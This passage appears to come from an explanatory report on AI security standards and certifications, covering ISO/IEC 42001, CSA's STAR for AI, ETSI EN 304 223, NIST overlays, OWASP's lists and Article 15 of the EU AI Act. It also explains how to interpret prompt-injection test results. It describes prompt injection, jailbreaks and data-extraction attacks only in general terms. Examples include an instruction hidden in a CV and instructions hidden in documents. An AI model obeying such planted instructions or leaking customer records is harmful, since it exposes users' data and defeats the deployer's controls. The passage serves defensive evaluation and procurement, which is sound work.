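| Top 10 lists | OWASP, a software security non-profit | Nothing; they rank risks | Nobody |
| Article 15 of the AI Act | European Union | Legal duties for high-risk systems | The provider, sometimes an outside body, and regulators |

FAR.AI's minimum standard for jailbreaks is the closest thing to a pass mark for measured resistance, but it doesn't cover adaptive attacks. Model developers and testing firms such as Gray Swan and PromptArmor provide other measurements.

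### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures with which a company runs its AI. India adopted the 2023 text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). To conform, the support company would go through these steps:

1. Managers decide which parts of the business the system covers.
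2. The company assesses its AI risks, including the likely consequences for individuals and society.
3. It chooses controls and compares them with the list in the standard's Annex A.
4. It writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the necessary controls and justifies any that it left out.
5. A manager approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk.
6. The company monitors whether the controls work, audits itself at planned intervals and corrects what it finds.

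The company doesn't have to use every control in the annex, and the controls are broad. One requires it to define how it will verify and validate its AI system, and by what criteria. The support company could decide to release the assistant only if no more than one injection in 1,000 succeeds, or it could set a target only for how often the assistant answers correctly. The standard doesn't set a maximum success rate for attacks, so the clinic can't tell from a certificate which of these the company chose.

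The guidance on controls gives data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion as examples of security threats specific to AI. A company that runs an agent ought to add prompt injection, but it has to think of that itself. The statement of applicability is therefore more informative than the certificate. The clinic should ask for the statement and check that the system's scope includes the assistant.

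### The AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA)'s AI Controls Matrix is much more detailed. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, and CSA keeps it aligned with its older matrix for cloud services (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). One domain, with 13 controls, covers protecting the model. A vendor could meet 95% of the objectives without meeting any of those 13, so the clinic should ask about them separately. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) describes the accompanying assessment and audit materials as at least as important as the added controls.

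Vendors can use the matrix to get listed in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry, at levels described in *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*. At Level 1, the vendor fills in a questionnaire about how its service implements the controls, with no outside audit. It can add a badge called Valid-AI-ted by having software validate the answers. This check may catch missing or vague answers, but it can't establish that a control exists. Level 2 requires an independent assessment, which can extend an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (for information security), an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 examination.

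The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) launched Level 2 of STAR for AI in November 2025, with Microsoft and the customer-support software company Zendesk as the first holders (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025), but the meaning of Level 2 has since changed. CSA's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* describes an initial version that relied on ISO/IEC 42001 certification for the management system and a completed questionnaire for the controls. CSA now says that assessors also cover the additional AI controls. A buyer who finds a Level 2 listing should check its date and how the company obtained it, and ask which controls an outside assessor examined.

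### The European baseline standard

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, succeeded the specification TS 104 223, with which Britain's NCSC had aligned its advice on prompt injection. It contains 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and much of what a buyer would most like to know falls under "should":

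| Subject | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Analyse threats and manage the risks | Include model inversion and membership inference in the analysis |
| Testing | Test before release and before deployment | Use independent testers with relevant skills |
| Model outputs | – | Check whether users could reconstruct training data or hidden parts of the model |
| Updates | Tell users before changing the model | Repeat the security tests after a major update |
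| Unsolved problems | Tell operators and users about threats that the developer can't resolve | Describe the possible effects and what users can do |

The most useful requirement against prompt injection is that an AI system have only the access to other systems that it needs for its function, and that the company assess the risk of that access. Like the least-privilege point in SOC 2, this gives an assessor grounds to object to an assistant that can search every customer's records.

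Another provision requires companies to design AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". ETSI defines these as specially crafted inputs that make a model produce errors or unintended outcomes, which covers both prompt injection and jailbreaks. No current model would pass if "withstand" meant resisting every attempt. But ETSI accepts that AI systems will remain riskier than other software even with controls, so an assessor would have to judge how much resistance is enough.

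ETSI defines model inversion as inferring sensitive information about the training data from a model's outputs. This includes much of what an extraction attack does, but not the recovery of tickets from stolen embeddings, since those tickets may never have been in any training data. A vendor could therefore analyse model inversion as ETSI defines it and overlook its vector database, although the general duty to protect sensitive data would still apply.

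National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026, to adopt EN 304 223. ETSI's separate specification for assessing conformance, TS 104 216, was still in development in January, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. If a vendor says it conforms to EN 304 223, the clinic should ask who assessed its conformance and how.

### NIST's overlays and OWASP's lists

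US federal agencies choose their security controls from a NIST catalogue, SP 800-53. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays for AI, including one for language-model assistants, one for single agents and one for groups of agents. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

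At that time, the project page offered an outline of only one overlay, for predictive AI (models that classify or forecast), which NIST (2026) issued in January as a discussion draft. A vendor that claims to follow NIST's overlay for assistants or agents therefore has no finished document to follow, though it can apply the ordinary SP 800-53 controls.

OWASP's lists are further along but have a different purpose. OWASP (2026) describes its August list of ten risks for language-model applications as grounded in thousands of real incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

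1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

Training-data leakage fits the second category and embedding inversion the ninth. Membership inference isn't in any of the titles, although it could come under the second. Jailbreaks count as prompt injection under the definition in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, which covers any input, even a legitimate user's, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend. A vendor that says it has "tested for OWASP's top risk" may therefore have tried only jailbreaks in a chat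 window, and not instructions hidden in documents.

OWASP has a second list, for agents, which it first published in December 2025. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* recommends that security teams use the two together. The support assistant falls under both because it writes answers and sends email. The lists are a good starting point for planning a test, but OWASP doesn't certify products against them.

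### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's security duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. An assistant that answers questions about parcels would not normally count as high-risk, so most of the support company's customers can't rely on these duties.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against poisoned data and models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

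Prompt injection fits this description well. For example, a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV is an outsider trying to change the output. Extraction, membership inference and inversion are attacks on confidentiality. Jailbreaks are a less certain fit because the attacker may be an authorised user, though a jailbreak can still be an input designed to cause a mistake.

Article 15 requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but not how well the system resists attack. A buyer could learn how often a hiring system ranks applicants correctly without learning how often a hidden instruction changes the ranking.

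These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. One stated reason is the delay in preparing technical standards.

A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Many products get a new model several times a year, so whether they have to comply may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

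### Why a certificate can't give a lasting success rate

An ISO certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year, but a measured success rate for injection attacks can go out of date in weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. On PromptArmor's test, GPT-6 Astra resisted injection far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If the support company had put the older model's figure on a certificate and then upgraded, the certificate would have overstated the risk. It could have understated the risk by as much if the company had switched to a weaker model to save money.

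Attacks change too, so a model that nobody could break in January may fail in March because someone has published a new method, even if its developer has changed nothing.

ETSI (2026) accepts that point-in-time audits are no longer sufficient for AI systems that keep changing, and its specification TS 104 008 sets out a method for automated, continuous assessment. This would help the support company notice when a new model or system prompt makes the assistant more vulnerable to attack. But an automated test that replays known attacks can make the assistant seem more secure than it is. Several defences stopped fixed injections but failed against adaptive ones.

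A certificate is better suited to controls that don't depend on the model. If ordinary code lets the assistant search only the sender's records, an auditor can inspect that code, and the finding holds until someone changes the code. The certificate could also cover a procedure, such as running attack tests before every release. The success rate of those attacks belongs in a dated test report that the company replaces with each release.

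A company that calls a language model through an API has to know when the model changes. Some providers let companies choose a fixed version, and ETSI's baseline standard recommends that developers offer versioned APIs and early access to updates. Without a fixed version, the model behind the company's assistant may change after the company has tested it.

### What a useful test report states

A success rate is hard to interpret without six pieces of information:

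- Model version: the exact version and its settings, including whether reasoning was on.
- System tested: whether testers attacked the model alone or the product, with its real tools, permissions and filters.
- Attacker's knowledge: what the testers knew about the defences, and whether they could revise an attack after it failed.
- Number of tries: how many different attacks they used, how often they repeated each one, and whether the rate is per try or per goal.
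- Success rate: the number of successes, what counted as success, who judged it, and the margin of error.
- Date: when the test took place.

The report should also show how well the product did its normal work with the same settings, because an assistant could resist every attack by refusing every request.

Suppose the support company reports that on November 20, testers who knew its system prompt and filters tried 300 different injections on the current assistant, with all its tools, and that none got another customer's data out. If each try had an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures would be (1 − *p*)^300. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

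(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

So the true rate could still be about 1%. Lower rates would often produce the same clean result:

| True success rate | Chance that all 300 tries fail |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

If the true success rate of attacks were 0.5%, the company would have more than a one-in-five chance of seeing no successful attacks in its test, but an attacker who sent 1,000 tickets would have a 99% chance of at least one success. To lower the upper limit to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 tries with no successes.

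The tries also have to be independent. If the testers wrote ten injections and ran each one 30 times, they would have 300 results but might have learned little more than from ten. In the worst case, where every repeat gives the same result, the upper limit is 26% instead of 1%. Even with 300 different injections, the limit applies only to attacks like those tested, and a more skilled attacker may succeed more often.

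A vendor that reports some successful attacks can give buyers much better evidence of security than one that reports none. Suppose one vendor's testers made 100 attacks and none succeeded, while another's made 3,000 and three succeeded. The first vendor's true rate of successful attacks could be as high as about 3%, while the second's is probably between 0.02% and 0.3%. This comparison assumes the tests were equally hard.

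### What a buyer can ask for

The right evidence depends on which parts of the product the vendor controls:

| Attack | Model developer | Company that fine-tunes | Company that only calls an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Results of adaptive attacks on the current version | A test of the whole product, repeated after each fine-tuning | A test of the whole product, and a list of its tools with the limits that code places on each |
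| Jailbreaks | The time or money that skilled testers needed, and the kinds of harm they tried | The developer's tests, repeated on the fine-tuned model | The provider's results, and how the company finds and blocks abusive users |
| Training-data leakage | Its terms on training with customer data, and extraction tests | What it removed from the training data, and results for planted canaries | The provider's terms on training and retention |
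| Membership inference | Its terms on training with customer data | The share of training records found at a 0.1% false positive rate, or ε if it claims differential privacy | Confirmation that the provider doesn't train on its requests |
| Model inversion | Who can obtain internal states | Access and deletion rules for embeddings, including copies | The same rules for its own embeddings and any outside database host |

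Vendors publish only some of this evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI release prompt injection test results for new models, and Anthropic has published detailed tests of its jailbreak classifiers. The large providers publish their terms on training and retention. Application companies more often advertise certificates, and some put their questionnaire answers in CSA's registry. The figures for extraction, membership inference and embedding inversion in earlier sections came from research papers, not from vendors' security documents. A buyer will therefore usually have to ask for results on a particular product.

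A small clinic may not have the influence to get a new test, but it can ask the support company which records the assistant can search, where the assistant can send data, and whether code or the system prompt enforces those limits. The company should be able to answer within a day. If the company points to a filter that "stops" prompt injection, the clinic should be more suspicious. David C warns against products that make this claim and recommends suppliers who understand how their products reduce the risk.

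### Do certified companies have fewer incidents?

No published study appears to show that companies with any of these certificates suffer fewer AI security incidents, and some of the certificates are too new to have much of a record. Microsoft was one of the first two holders of STAR for AI Level 2 in November 2025, and in 2026 researchers disclosed the SearchLeak and ReLeak attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Certifying a company therefore doesn't guarantee that its products are free of serious injection flaws. These attacks don't show that certification is useless, however, because Microsoft's products attract far more researchers than most, and a certificate may not cover all of a company's products.

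Incident counts are also a poor measure of this risk. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says few clear cases reach public databases because security teams work hard to prevent injection. That is plausible, but criminals may also prefer easier methods, or many injections may go unnoticed.

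Certified companies might report more incidents than uncertified ones, since ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control on planning how to tell users about incidents. A fairer study would run the same adaptive attacks on certified and uncertified products and compare the success rates.
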